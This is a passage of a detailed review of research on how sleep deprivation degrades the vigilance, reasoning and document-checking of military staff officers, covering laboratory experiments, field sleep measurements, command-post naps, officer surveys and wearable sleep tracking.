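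Even the estimate without a deadline may be optimistic, because accuracy in self-paced arithmetic also declines if the work goes on long enough. In a 1969 experiment by Donnell, people did sums for an hour at a time. After 32 hours without sleep, they attempted fewer sums within ten minutes of starting, but their accuracy did not fall until they had worked for 50 minutes. After 64 hours without sleep, it fell after ten minutes. Naitoh also reports early results from a Navy experiment in which volunteers added columns of five two-digit numbers. The researchers had told them not to sacrifice accuracy for speed, but their speed and accuracy both declined.

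Pooled results also cast some doubt on the idea that sleep loss slows people down without making them less accurate. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (2010), Lim and Dinges combined 70 articles on people who had stayed awake for up to 48 hours. Within each type of mental task where both speed and accuracy were measured, they found no significant difference between the effects on the two. An earlier analysis of 27 studies, which they summarize, had found that speed generally suffered more.

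Lim and Dinges found the largest effects on simple attention, where lapses worsened by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Accuracy on reasoning tests fell by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, which could have been due to chance. They also note that several studies found stable scores on the logic test that Angus and Heslegrave used. The Canadian drop to 26% is therefore unusually large, but it measures correct answers per minute and so includes slowing. The pooled reasoning figure measures only accuracy.

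### Constant work and occasional tests

Angus and Heslegrave think earlier experiments underestimated the effects of sleep loss because they tested people infrequently. They compare their results with those of Haslam, whose second trial, Early Call II, kept ten infantrymen without scheduled sleep for 90 hours. The soldiers dug and held a defensive position, fought off mock attacks and took logic and decoding tests three times a day.

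In Angus and Heslegrave's comparison, British logic scores fell to 71% of normal after 24 hours and 35% after 48, while Canadian scores fell to 57% and 26%. British coding scores did not change until the second night, when they fell to about 50%. The Canadian women's coding scores fell to 72% on the first night and 41% on the second.

The soldiers could save some effort for the tests, whereas the students had been doing mental work all day. Haslam's observations fit this explanation. The soldiers' scores on the pop-up targets rose on the third day without sleep, when an important visitor came to the range. They also did better on the logic test at 0100 than at 1300, probably because they had spent the three or four hours before the 0100 test in a warm, dry building.

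However, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from workload, because the two groups also differed in sex, training and surroundings, and nobody in the Canadian laboratory took the same tests with lighter work in between. The Canadian losses were also not larger on every test. In a 1981 Navy experiment, detections of tones fell to 60% and 35% of normal, slightly lower than in Canada. Angus and Heslegrave point out that the Navy's test lasted 50 minutes and theirs only 30, which would make it easier to sustain performance on theirs.

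Better evidence comes from within the experiment. In *The effects of task duration and work-session location on performance degradation*, Heslegrave and Angus (1985) compared one-minute tests taken just after a short break with the same tests taken about 40 minutes later, in the middle of a work session. Once the women were short of sleep, they gave fewer correct answers mid-session than after a break on the reaction test, the logic test and both kinds of subtraction. The gap widened as the experiment went on, except on the simpler subtraction.

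The break may have refreshed the participants, the work may have tired them, or they may have made a special effort at the start of a session. Heslegrave and Angus could not separate these explanations. Under any of them, an officer who seems sharp when the commander stops by after a break may be working noticeably more slowly later in the same stack of reports.

Belenky and colleagues concluded from the Canadian results that rest breaks slow the decline even when nobody can sleep. By the second night, the women still scored better on tests after a break, but they felt almost as tired as they did in the middle of a session.

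In the Canadian experiment, the one-minute reaction and logic tests detected sleep loss as well as the ten-minute versions. Heslegrave and Angus used this result to challenge Wilkinson's earlier recommendation that a test last at least 30 minutes, and preferably an hour, to detect the effects of one lost night. Wilkinson had reasoned that people could rouse themselves for a shorter test. Heslegrave and Angus suggest that people under a constant heavy load have no reserves left to do this, even at the start of a test.

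A one-minute test would fit into a working headquarters more easily than the usual ten-minute psychomotor vigilance test. But this result came from ten one-minute trials per person in each block, averaged over twelve people. A single trial would be a much less reliable way to judge whether one officer is fit to approve an order.

Early Call II also shows that performance can recover unevenly. After the 90 hours, the soldiers were allowed four hours of sleep a night, and by the third day their logic scores at 1300 and 0100 had returned to about 80% of normal. At 0545, soon after waking, their scores still averaged only about 35%, and most of the men could not start the logic test within five minutes of waking. Decoding, which Haslam calls a more mechanical task, averaged about 66% at that hour. An officer woken before dawn might therefore copy a grid reference fairly well but still struggle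 to follow an argument.

### From students to staff officers

A small experiment with military participants points in the same direction as the self-paced tests. In *The Effect of Accumulated Sleep Loss on Usability* (Delfabbro, Fidock and colleagues, 2015), 13 people carried out tasks on software that imitated a digital command-and-control system. They went one night without sleep, then slept five hours on each of the next two nights. Their efficiency fell, but their effectiveness and their satisfaction with the software did not change. Efficiency recovered slightly after the second five-hour night but did not return to its original level. With only 13 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of effectiveness. The participants also lost less sleep than the Canadian women had by their second night, when the women's scores were worst.

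The Canadian women had one day of military training, so they lacked the habits and knowledge of an experienced duty officer. Experience might have protected some of their performance, as practice seems to have done for the British soldiers' shooting. But the women started well rested, after eight hours in bed. Officers in the middle of an operation may already be short of sleep when a sleepless night begins, and would then probably do worse.

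Like the artillery study, this one had no comparison group that did the same work with normal sleep. The sharp drops before dawn still suggest that sleep loss and the body clock played a large part in the decline.

Nobody planted errors for the women to find, which is the study's most important gap for document review. They produced their own answers and listened for tones, but did not check anyone else's work. The logic test came closest to this kind of checking, but half of its statements were false, whereas nearly every line of a staff product is correct.

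Angus and Heslegrave also report only how many of the short tones the women detected, not how often they pressed the key for an ordinary one. Without that false-alarm rate, d' (sensitivity) and c (response bias) cannot be calculated, so the women may have become worse at telling the tones apart, more reluctant to respond, or unresponsive for a few seconds at a time.

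## Walter Reed's studies of lost nights and short nights

Two years before the results from the Canadian women appeared, Thorne and colleagues at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research published a study of volunteers who took mental tests on a computer while staying awake for 72 hours. The Canadian women stopped work after 54 hours. Belenky and colleagues summarize Thorne's results in their chapter on continuous combat and give the rule of thumb that a person's ability to do useful mental work falls by 25% for every successive 24 hours awake.

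### A quarter less work for every day awake

Useful work here means throughput. By this rule, an officer who correctly judges 57 of 60 lines an hour when rested would correctly judge about 43 after 24 hours awake. The officer could do this by checking 45 lines as carefully as before, with about two wrong judgements, or by checking all 60 at 71% accuracy, with about 17 wrong judgements. Throughput is the same in both cases, but the work is much more dangerous to rely on in the second. According to the chapter, sleep-deprived people usually give up speed to preserve accuracy.

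The phrase "25 percent for every successive 24 h" has two possible meanings. If each day removes a quarter of the rested level, the share remaining after *d* days is 1 − 0.25*d*. If each day removes a quarter of the previous day's level, the share is 0.75 to the power *d*.

| Time awake | Linear reading | Compounding reading |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 75% | 75% |
| 48 hours | 50% | 56% |
| 72 hours | 25% | 42% |

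The choice of reading makes little difference for the first two days but a good deal by the third. On the linear reading, a person could do no useful work after four days.

Either reading may be too generous for the hours before dawn. The Canadian women's scores on the self-paced tests were already below half of normal about 46 hours after they got up. They had worked almost without a break, and it was 0500, during the circadian low. A rule based only on hours awake does not account for the time of day.

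McNally and colleagues entered Thorne's results into an Army computer model to estimate how many rounds each gun in an artillery unit would land accurately per day if the soldiers slept four, five, six or seven hours a night. In the model, the unit on four hours had three more hours a day to fire than the unit on seven, and for two or three days it delivered more rounds. After that it delivered fewer, and its output kept falling.

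A soldier who sleeps four hours is awake for 20, and one who sleeps seven is awake for 17. If both work the whole time they are awake, the first gets more done only if their hourly output stays above 85% of the second's. But no real unit took part, and the calculation assumed that short nights impair people in the same way as no sleep, only more slowly. Testing that assumption required restricting people's sleep for many days in a row.

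### Seven short nights

Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003), in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, studied short nights in 66 volunteers aged 24 to 62 who held commercial driving licenses. The volunteers lived in a laboratory for two weeks without caffeine or nicotine. They spent eight hours in bed on each of the first three nights, then three, five, seven or nine hours a night for seven nights, depending on their group, and then eight hours again for three recovery nights. Everyone got up at 0700, so the shorter nights began later.

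The volunteers took the ten-minute psychomotor vigilance test four times a day, between 0900 and 2100. A counter lit up on a hand-held device at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and they pressed a button with the thumb as fast as they could. A response slower than half a second counted as a lapse, so lapses include delays much shorter than the microsleeps described earlier. Equipment problems reduced the number of volunteers with complete results to 56.

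| Time in bed | Average sleep | Lapses during the week | Third day of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 7.9 hours | No change | No change |
| 7 hours | 6.3 hours | No clear change | Slower than at the start |
| 5 hours | 4.7 hours | Above the starting level on days 6 and 7 | Slower, with more lapses |
| 3 hours | 2.9 hours | Above the starting level from day 3, and still rising on day 7 | Slower, with more lapses |

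The paper's statistical thresholds give a minimum size for these changes. By the sixth day, the five-hour group had at least 3.9 more lapses per test than at the start, on a test with roughly 100 signals. On the seventh day, the three-hour group averaged at least 6.7 more lapses than the five-hour group.

In the three- and five-hour groups, even the fastest tenth of responses became slower, so lapses did not explain all of the decline. A later comparison, *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, found that the slowest tenth of responses slowed much more than the fastest tenth. Tired people therefore seem to respond slightly slowly all the time, with occasional severe delays.

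Belenky and colleagues concluded that people who sleep at least about four hours a night can settle at a stable but reduced level of performance, and that people who sleep less get worse every day. The four-hour figure is an estimate based on the three-hour group, which kept declining, and the five-hour group, which seemed to level off, since no group slept four hours.

The slow recovery was more surprising. The three-hour group improved sharply after one eight-hour night, but then stopped improving and stayed below its starting level. The five-hour group showed no significant recovery in three days. The evidence that seven hours in bed did harm is weaker. That group's speed fell significantly below its starting level only during the recovery days, and it never differed significantly from the nine-hour group's.

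People usually recover quickly from a single long stretch awake, so Belenky and colleagues argued that the effects of short nights differ in kind, not just in degree. They speculated that the brain adapts to short nights by limiting its own capacity and takes days to lift the limit, but their experiment did not test this. Spaeth, Goel and Dinges (2012), in *Managing neurobehavioral capability when social expediency trumps biological imperatives*, describe a related proposal that a second, slower form of sleep pressure builds up over days and affects how quickly performance declines during each period awake. If so, an officer could start a shift reasonably well after one good night and then decline faster than usual.

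Spaeth and colleagues also describe a larger experiment in which 142 adults spent four hours in bed on each of five nights, then had a single recovery night of between zero and ten hours. Longer recovery nights helped more, but even ten hours did not bring vigilance back to normal. Accuracy may take longer to return than speed. In *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods*, reaction times on a mental task returned to normal within seven days of recovery, but accuracy only partly returned. After a hard week, one full night of sleep may therefore not be enough to bring a staff's checking back to standard.

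### Fourteen short nights

A longer experiment at the University of Pennsylvania casts doubt on the idea that performance levels off. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. Some went three nights without sleep, and the researchers randomly assigned the others to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights.

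*Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) reports that volunteers in the short-night groups took the psychomotor vigilance test every two hours while awake. The less time they had in bed, the faster their lapses increased, and their performance showed no sign of adaptation over the two weeks. The six-hour group slept about 5.5 hours a night, more than Walter Reed's five-hour group did, yet it kept getting worse. Walter Reed's plateau may therefore have been a decline too slow to detect in 13 people over one week. The Pennsylvania result is the safer guide for operations longer than a week.

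By the end, the groups on four and six hours had deficits equivalent to as much as two nights without sleep. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary on a company website, reports that on vigilance and working memory, the six-hour group ended at about the level of people who had missed one night, and only the four-hour group reached the two-night level. The summary puts the four-hour group at only the one-night level on serial arithmetic. The ability to check numbers may therefore hold up somewhat better than vigilance during a long run of short nights.

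Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses from both kinds of sleep loss rose almost in a straight line with one measure, the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours per waking period. Someone who spends six hours in bed each night is up for 18 hours a day, or 2.16 hours over the limit, which adds up to about 30 hours after 14 days. With four hours in bed, the total passes 30 hours on the eighth day. An officer who gets up at 0600 and is still working at 0400 on the second night has been awake for 46 hours, which is also about 30 hours over.

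These equivalences are rough. The limit has a standard error of 0.73 hours, and moving it by that much in either direction puts the total for 14 six-hour nights between 20 and 40 hours. The calculation also ignores time of day, so the officer at 0400 is probably worse off than someone with the same total in the afternoon.

*Sleep Dispatch*, the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research's guide for soldiers, states that five nights with less than five hours of sleep cause a 20% "cognitive deficiency," about as bad as a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. It gives no source for this claim. It also reports that soldiers' ability to identify and shoot the enemy fell by 220% after a field exercise, which is impossible because an ability cannot fall by more than 100%. The 20% figure is plausible given the laboratory results, but it is too poorly supported to use in a planning table.

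### Does complex thinking fail first?

Researchers disagree about which abilities suffer most. In the combat chapter, Belenky and colleagues argue that sleep loss degrades the most complex mental functions, such as understanding a situation and adapting plans as it changes, but not simple physical skills. They cite early brain scans showing that people's brains used less glucose after 48 hours awake, particularly in the frontal areas, which help with planning and control.

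They also describe a firefight in the 1991 Gulf War, whose American crews Belenky interviewed. The crews' platoon had been operating for more than 48 hours with only brief, broken sleep when a column of Iraqi vehicles ran into its line at about 0100. Crews on the right of the line destroyed two American vehicles on the left, though all the Americans survived. The crews had aimed accurately, but they thought they were firing forward when they were firing along their own line. Belenky and colleagues see this as a loss of orientation with the basic skill intact. The incident fits their view, but rested crews might also have lost their bearings at night among burning vehicles.

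The pooled laboratory results suggest the opposite. Lim and Dinges found that one or two nights without sleep affected simple attention most and hardly changed accuracy on reasoning tests. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* (Smithies, Toth and colleagues, 2021) cites a later meta-analysis by Lowe and colleagues with a similar result for short nights.

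Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "simple." Belenky and colleagues use it for practiced actions that people do at their own pace, such as firing at a fixed target. In the meta-analyses, simple tasks are mostly monotonous ones in which people wait for a signal. In the chapter's own example, British soldiers' shooting held up on a fixed target but fell below 10% of normal on pop-up targets after 90 hours awake. Hitting pop-up targets depends on vigilance far more than on complex thought, so on this point the chapter and the meta-analyses agree.

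The word "complex" also covers different kinds of task. A typical reasoning test has fixed rules, lasts a few minutes and is fairly interesting. Smithies and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which sleep-deprived people kept up their performance on demanding tasks by drawing on additional brain areas. A dull task does not seem to rouse people enough to trigger this compensation. But the compensation seems to favor information people already have in mind, and may make it harder to replace that information when the situation changes. The platoon and the artillery teams with outdated maps both had trouble keeping up with a changing situation, which a reasoning test with fixed rules does not measure. Other experiments directly test whether sleep loss also makes people cling to a belief after evidence has overturned it.

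Smithies and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people whose jobs demand hard thinking under pressure, such as soldiers, pilots and doctors. In 14 articles on short nights, these people generally got worse at monotonous tests. They mostly performed about as well as usual on more engaging tasks, except when they had to shift their attention or update what they were holding in mind. The declines on monotonous tests did not always carry over to monotonous parts of their jobs.

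Some losses on complex tests may also go undetected. Spaeth and colleagues point out that people improve with practice when they repeat a test, which can cancel out the effect of tiredness. People also differ so much in ability that one person's worst score without sleep can be better than another's best score when rested. The psychomotor vigilance test largely avoids both problems, so the same amount of harm is easier to detect with it than with a test of planning.

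### Army pilots awake for 34 hours

*Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue* (Kelley, Vogl and colleagues, 2026) reports an Army experiment that tested several of these abilities in the same people. Eleven Army helicopter pilots stayed awake for up to 34 hours, though one of them withdrew partway through.

In one test, the pilots watched a rapid stream of digits for target sequences. As the night went on, they became slower and less accurate, and their sensitivity, d', fell. In a working-memory test, they judged whether each item in a series matched the one shown a set number of steps earlier. Sensitivity fell there too, but the response criterion, c, did not change significantly. On this test, at least, the tired pilots became worse at telling matches from mismatches, rather than just more reluctant to report a match. If document checking works the same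 way, telling a tired officer to flag more lines would not solve the problem.

On the Stroop test, the pilots had to name the ink color of a color word and ignore the word itself. Their performance did not change, but they scored above 90% throughout, so the test may have been too easy to show a loss.

The simulator flights suggest that an easy task is not always safer for a tired person. After 24 to 25 hours awake, the pilots controlled their descent worst on the busier flights. After 32 to 33 hours, they held their airspeed worst on the quieter ones, and the researchers saw some of them nodding off. A staff officer monitoring a quiet message feed could face the same risk.

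Kelley and colleagues had only ten complete sets of results. The flying tasks also differed between sessions, which may explain some of this pattern. The pilots failed more secondary cockpit tasks, such as fuel calculations, in the second session than in the first. By then they had been awake for only eight or nine hours, so sleep loss cannot explain that rise.

### Some people cope much better than others

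In the 2003 Walter Reed study, the standard deviation of response speed in the three-hour group doubled, from 0.50 at the start to 1.01 on the seventh day, while in the nine-hour group it fell slightly. Some people on three hours must have declined far more than others, which the group's average doesn't show.

Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, found evidence that these differences in vulnerability reflect a stable trait. According to Spaeth and colleagues, the same people remained vulnerable or resistant on separate laboratory visits, whether or not they had slept well beforehand.

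A commander may not be able to tell who can be trusted at 0400, because resistance to sleep loss may not carry over from one kind of work to another. Spaeth and colleagues cite studies in which some people lost mainly sustained attention and others mainly working memory, so an officer who never misses a radio call at night could still be poor at keeping figures in mind. In 2012 it was also unknown whether people who cope well with one sleepless night cope equally well with a run of short ones. Recovery may also vary, and the review *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults* notes that no reliable biological marker yet shows how a person will respond to recovery sleep.

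### "Are you fit to sign this off?"

A chief of staff who asks a tired officer this question wants to know whether the officer's work has suffered. The officer can more easily report how sleepy he or she feels, but that may not reflect how well he or she is working.

In the 2003 Walter Reed study, the volunteers rated their sleepiness on a scale from 1 (alert and wide awake) to 7 (about to fall asleep). Only the three-hour group's ratings rose significantly, although the five-hour group also became slower and had more lapses. The three-hour group's ratings returned to normal during recovery, but its performance did not. An officer who gets one good night's sleep after a bad week may therefore feel rested and still be slow.

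Van Dongen and colleagues found much the same over two weeks. Their volunteers felt sleepier soon after the short nights began, but sleepiness ratings then rose only slightly while performance kept getting worse. The ratings did not differ reliably between people on four hours and people on six, though the four-hour group was considerably more impaired.

People notice a single sleepless night more easily. The helicopter pilots felt much sleepier as their 34 hours went on. But their ratings of their own performance on the multitasking test, the memory test and the simulator flights did not change significantly, even though their scores on the two tests fell. They seemed unaware of this decline. With so few pilots, however, the study could have missed a modest change in the ratings.

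An officer who answers "no" should therefore be taken seriously, but a "yes" after a week of short nights is weak evidence. It would be more useful to ask when the officer last woke up and how long he or she slept on each of the past seven nights. Those answers also need some correction, because Spaeth and colleagues report that people overstate their sleep by an average of 0.8 hours compared with a wrist monitor, and the monitor overstated sleep by about 18 minutes in one study. An officer who claims five hours a night may be getting about four, the level below which Walter Reed expected people to get worse every day.

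Measuring performance directly would avoid relying on the officer's judgement. Belenky and colleagues called for more effort to define fitness for duty by performance, partly because the vigilance test had separated their groups more reliably than a measure of how quickly people fell asleep. WRAIR has since helped develop 2B-Alert, a phone app that predicts a person's alertness from recent sleep and uses occasional short reaction tests to adjust its predictions to how that person responds to sleep loss. Such tests should better predict whether an officer will catch the missing escort on line 143 than whether the same officer will question the impossible convoy.

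## How much headquarters staffs sleep in the field

The laboratory results apply to a headquarters only if its officers sleep as little as the volunteers did. The best evidence on how much officers sleep comes from the National Training Center in California, where US Army units fight mock battles.

### Sleep by rank at the National Training Center

Walter Reed researchers studied sleep during 14-day exercises for battalion-sized task forces. Belenky and colleagues report in their combat chapter that soldiers in squads and vehicle crews averaged seven to eight hours a night, while people at battalion and brigade level averaged little more than four. A gap of three hours a night adds up to 42 hours over 14 days, more than five full nights of sleep.

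*Sleep Deprivation*, a chapter of a Marine Corps manual, cites Army guidance that continuous operations need careful planning so everyone gets at least four hours of sleep in every 24. The staffs' average was barely above this minimum, so some members probably slept less.

Junior soldiers improved over the exercise, but towards the end their seniors were "droning." The word comes from Ranger School, a 58-day Army course in which students averaged 3.2 hours of sleep a night in one study and 3.6 in another. Students who are droning can keep walking and will respond if challenged, but they struggle to grasp their situation or act on their own initiative. An officer in this state might correctly answer a direct question about the impossible convoy but not think to raise the problem unprompted.

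The sleep figures are more useful than the description of how sleep affected performance. Belenky and colleagues do not say how many people they studied, when they studied them, or how they measured sleep, and they give no performance scores. Two weeks of practice may also improve a crew's drills more than a staff's planning, even if both sleep well.

The chapter does not explain why sleep fell as rank and echelon (level of command) rose, but the nature of the work may be one reason. Once a tank crew has parked, refueled and posted a guard, most of its members can sleep until the next order. The battalion staff has to write that order while the crews sleep, then follow the battle when they move. The brigade staff has to finish its own order earlier, so that the battalions have time to write theirs. Shifts also help senior people less because they are harder to replace. Many soldiers can stand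 guard, but only one or two officers may have the authority to approve a fire plan.

Military culture may add to the problem. Miller, Shattuck and Matsangas (2011), in *Sleep and Fatigue Issues in Continuous Operations*, describe an attitude that encourages people to stoically deny needing sleep. They add that leaders who are short of sleep seem less able to recognize the problem in themselves or their subordinates.

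### Naps in the corner of the command post

When Walter Reed researchers advised combat units to sleep more, commanders often tried it and came back disappointed, typically complaining that they felt no better after a four-hour nap. When the researchers asked where they had napped, a typical answer was "in the corner of my TOC." A TOC, or tactical operations center, is the command post from which a staff runs the battle. People talk and move around in it all night, and the radios give off bursts of static.

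Belenky and colleagues explain the complaint with a 1987 experiment by Bonnet, who played a tone to sleeping volunteers every two or three minutes and made it louder until they responded. One group had to wake up fully, move and speak. A second group had only to shift position. For the third, a change in the brain-wave recording was enough. All three groups slept for nearly the normal total time, but their alertness and performance the next day showed that the sleep had lost its restorative value.

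Belenky and colleagues suggest that noise in the command post caused frequent arousals of the third kind. The commanders lay still and silent, so they seemed to be asleep throughout. The researchers call this a hypothesis and report no brain-wave recordings from a command post that would test it. Another possibility is that the commanders judged their naps while still groggy from waking. Four hours may also be too little to make anyone feel rested after several days of short sleep, even in a quiet room.

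How restorative sleep is depends largely on how often noise interrupts it. Belenky states in later lecture slides, *Lifting the Fog of Fatigue*, that waking every two or three minutes abolishes the benefit of sleep, but that sleep interrupted at intervals of 20 minutes or more is as restorative as unbroken sleep. If so, constant radio static could ruin a nap, but an occasional visitor would not.

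More recent experiments have found milder effects than Bonnet did. In *Impact of Sleep Fragmentation on Cognition and Fatigue* (2022), Benkirane, Delwiche and colleagues disturbed the sleep of 16 healthy adults on three consecutive nights by playing beeps and firecracker sounds every one to two minutes, just loud enough to change their brain waves without waking them. The volunteers slept about as long as they did on three quiet nights, but felt more tired. After the first disturbed night, they did worse on the Stroop test of inhibition, which the helicopter pilots also took, but not on tests of memory, vigilance or verbal fluency.

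These volunteers had an easier night than a commander in a tactical operations center. They spent nearly eight hours in bed, the sounds began only after their first sleep cycle, and the experimenters paused the sounds whenever someone woke up. The nap experiment in *Random auditory stimulation during sleep disturbs traveling slow waves and declarative memory* is closer to the commander's situation. Sounds played at random moments reduced deep sleep but hardly shortened the nap, and general alertness stayed mostly intact.

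*The effect of sleep fragmentation on daytime function* (2002) concludes that broken sleep is less restorative than continuous sleep, but notes that the number of brain-wave arousals correlates only modestly and inconsistently with sleepiness. Noise therefore probably made the commanders' naps less useful, but perhaps not worthless. Officers who report four hours of sleep should still be asked where they slept.

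### Officers back from Iraq and Afghanistan

Miller and colleagues surveyed 49 male Army officers who were taking an advanced infantry course at Fort Benning, Georgia. They excluded two who had never deployed to combat and one who reported ten deployments in six years. Thirty-eight of the remaining 46 were captains, and the average age was 29. Captains fill many staff posts, but the group was not a sample of headquarters staffs. The officers estimated how much of their latest deployment they had spent at each pace of operations, and how long they had slept.

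| Pace of operations | Share of deployment | Average sleep per day |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46.7% | 3.9 hours |
| Moderate | 36.3% | 6.0 hours |
| Low | 17.5% | 7.8 hours |

These figures imply an average of about 5.3 hours of sleep a day over the whole deployment. At a high pace, the officers reported about as much sleep as the staffs at the National Training Center got. The true figure may be lower, since people tend to overstate their sleep. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 hours at a high pace, so some officers were probably sleeping less than two and a half hours a day.

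Army policy required units to make and carry out sleep plans, but 37 of the 46 officers said nobody had briefed them on one during their latest deployment. About three-quarters said their unit never or rarely encouraged or monitored naps. Two-thirds said it never or rarely set aside dark or quiet places to rest, and half said it never or rarely tried to enforce sleep schedules. Nearly 60% of the officers never or rarely napped when the pace was high.

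A briefing on a sleep plan did not guarantee that the unit followed it. Six of the nine officers who had received a briefing agreed that their unit managed sleep well, compared with about a quarter of the others. Miller and colleagues also scored each unit on its use of shifts, naps, rest areas and sleep schedules. Units that had briefed a plan scored somewhat higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.09), and three of the nine scored very low.

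### The 2021 report to Congress

Congress later required a wider study, the Department of Defense's *Study on Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Readiness* (2021), which reviewed two decades of research and found that short sleep was typical among active-duty personnel. In the most recent survey it cites, 64% of service members reported sleeping less than seven hours a night, compared with roughly 28 to 37% of American adults. Among Army personnel in Afghanistan, the figure was 86%.

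The report defines sleep deprivation as sleep so inadequate that it harms a person's military effectiveness. The surveys only count hours of sleep, so they do not show how many people were working badly. People's own assessments are also inconclusive. In a 2015 survey, 56% of service members said they slept less than they needed to do their jobs well, but the report notes that only a minority say sleep loss affects their overall performance.

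The report's findings on leadership fit the officers' accounts. In Army surveys, 26% of leaders encouraged adequate sleep, 24% worked to provide a suitable place for it, and 35% considered it important in planning operations. Sleeping areas close to round-the-clock work tend to be noisy, according to the report, which recommends considering sleep when choosing where people work. This supports moving the commander's cot out of the command post, whether or not the hypothesis about hidden arousals is right.

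According to the report, infantry officers typically got four hours of sleep a night when the pace of operations was high. This figure closely matches the survey by Miller and colleagues and probably comes from it, so it should not count as independent confirmation. The report's main findings include no separate figure for headquarters staffs.

### Newer measurements and wearable devices

The National Training Center figures are still the best comparison of sleep between staffs and the units below them, but they are more than 30 years old. Staffs now work with digital maps, video feeds and chat messages, which may have changed who stays awake and for how long.

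Most newer field studies have followed people outside headquarters staffs. WRAIR lists studies of armored units, officer cadets, infantry instructors and special operations infantry. In *Sleep and Infantry Battle Drill Performance in Special Operations Soldiers*, Mantua, Shevchik and colleagues (2022) studied sleep and battle drills in 15 junior soldiers. A search found no newer sleep measurements of headquarters staffs, although some may exist.

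Wearable devices could make such measurements routine. In *Operationalizing Sleep Science*, Fyle and Nixon describe how the 18th Field Artillery Brigade, which operates truck-mounted rocket launchers, tried to give its commanders sleep data. Soldiers wore the devices and synced them with their own phones, and software displayed how much each person had slept and how much sleep debt they had. The brigade then uploaded screenshots to Maven, a military system that combines battlefield data, and presented them at the regular command briefing. An occupational therapist on the brigade staff helped interpret the data.

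During a ten-day training evaluation, 40 soldiers in one battalion had an average sleep debt of 5.73 hours, with a range from zero to 16.91. The night shift had built up a substantial debt, and the brigade changed its planning as a result. This matters for document review because the night shift is most likely to be checking an order at 0400. A commander who saw only the average would not know whether the officer approving the order had a debt of nearly 17 hours.

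Fyle and Nixon also report a lower risk of fatigue-related incidents, but they give no incident counts and no comparison with a unit without the data. They do not explain how the software calculated sleep debt, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the hours recorded at the National Training Center. The project shows that a brigade can include sleep data in its command briefings, but it does not yet show that doing so reduces mistakes.

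### A platoon that lost track of its front

The 1991 firefight in which tired American crews destroyed two of their own platoon's vehicles illustrates how hard it is to trace a particular mistake in the field to lost sleep. According to Belenky and colleagues, the platoon had stopped its six Bradleys, armored vehicles that carry infantry, at dusk to watch for the enemy and did not plan to move before morning. The crews saw hot spots moving towards them in their thermal sights but, for reasons that later interviews did not uncover, only watched until the vehicles, an Iraqi column, ran into their line.

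The column met the line at an angle near its left end. The two Bradleys there were maneuvering around the first burning Iraqi vehicles when the crews on the right fired on them. Those crews were sensibly treating anything in front of them as hostile, but they had lost track of which direction was front.

Belenky, a regimental psychiatrist during the war, debriefed the people involved soon afterwards. Such interviews can help establish the order of events and what the crews believed at the time, and can rule out some causes, in this case poor aim. The crews' long wait is also relevant to staff work. They had noticed the signal but had not worked out what it meant, much as a staff officer can read the convoy's arrival time without asking whether it is possible.

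The interviews cannot show that lack of sleep caused either failure. The crews' recollections were the only evidence of how little they had slept, and people may remember events differently once they know the outcome.

Studying only the incidents that went wrong also makes it hard to tell whether sleep loss caused them. In *Cognitive Readiness in Network-Centric Operations*, Wesensten, Belenky and Balkin (2005) write that the Gulf War debriefings showed that friendly fire often resulted from a loss of orientation. They also praise the lead troop of Belenky's regiment at the Battle of 73 Easting, where 21 American vehicles destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes without casualties. They do not mention how much those crews had slept. If the crews were just as tired as those involved in friendly fire, sleep loss alone would be a poor explanation for it. Investigators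 would need sleep records from units that made such mistakes and from units that fought in similar conditions without making them.

### Tired people in a networked force

In network-centric operations, computer networks give every level of command, down to the individual soldier, a shared and detailed picture of the battlefield. Wesensten and colleagues write that networked soldiers will not necessarily face heavier mental demands, or suffer more from lost sleep, than other soldiers.

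They argue that people are the weakest point in the system, and that results depend more on them as the equipment improves. A decentralized network can route signals around a broken connection, so its equipment is fairly resilient. But the information is useful only if somebody understands it and acts on it, and modern forces have fewer spare people to take over when that person fails.

Wesensten and colleagues also think a network could partly protect tired soldiers. Soldiers who can see the enemy long before the enemy sees them have more time to decide, so slow thinking does them less harm. This advantage shrinks if the enemy has a similar network, and then the better-rested side may win. The extra time makes up only for slowness, so it does not help an officer who never thinks to look for an error.

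Lindsay and Dyche (2012), in *Sleep Disturbance Implications for Modern Military Operations*, make the stronger claim that soldiers must now process information at an unprecedented level. They also expect that technology running day and night will push people towards working the same hours. WRAIR similarly expects future soldiers to sort through large amounts of information and spot threats at the times of day when they are least alert. None of these papers measures whether networked staffs sleep less or make more mistakes than earlier staffs did.

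Lindsay and Dyche also point out that a tired soldier's work goes back into the network, where other people rely on it. If a battalion officer enters a wrong fuel figure at 0400, it can end up in several units' plans.

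## Noticing that a claim is wrong after sleep loss

If a wrong fuel figure has spread through several units' plans and its source is also wrong, staff officers can catch the error only by noticing that the figure is implausible. Sleep researchers know less about the abilities this requires than about reaction times. In *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, Harrison and Horne (2000) complained that their field had favored simple, monotonous tests over realistic decisions.

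### Four steps in a plausibility check

To catch the water convoy's impossible timetable, an officer has to do four things:

1. **Hold a current picture.** The officer has to know that the route now follows a mountain track and that the trucks will drive it without headlights.
2. **Compare the claim with the picture.** The timetable has loaded trucks covering 120 kilometers in an hour, which they cannot do on such a track.
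3. **Register the mismatch.** The comparison has to raise enough doubt to interrupt the reading.
4. **Act on it.** The officer has to query the entry or hold the annex back, even with the order due out at 0430.

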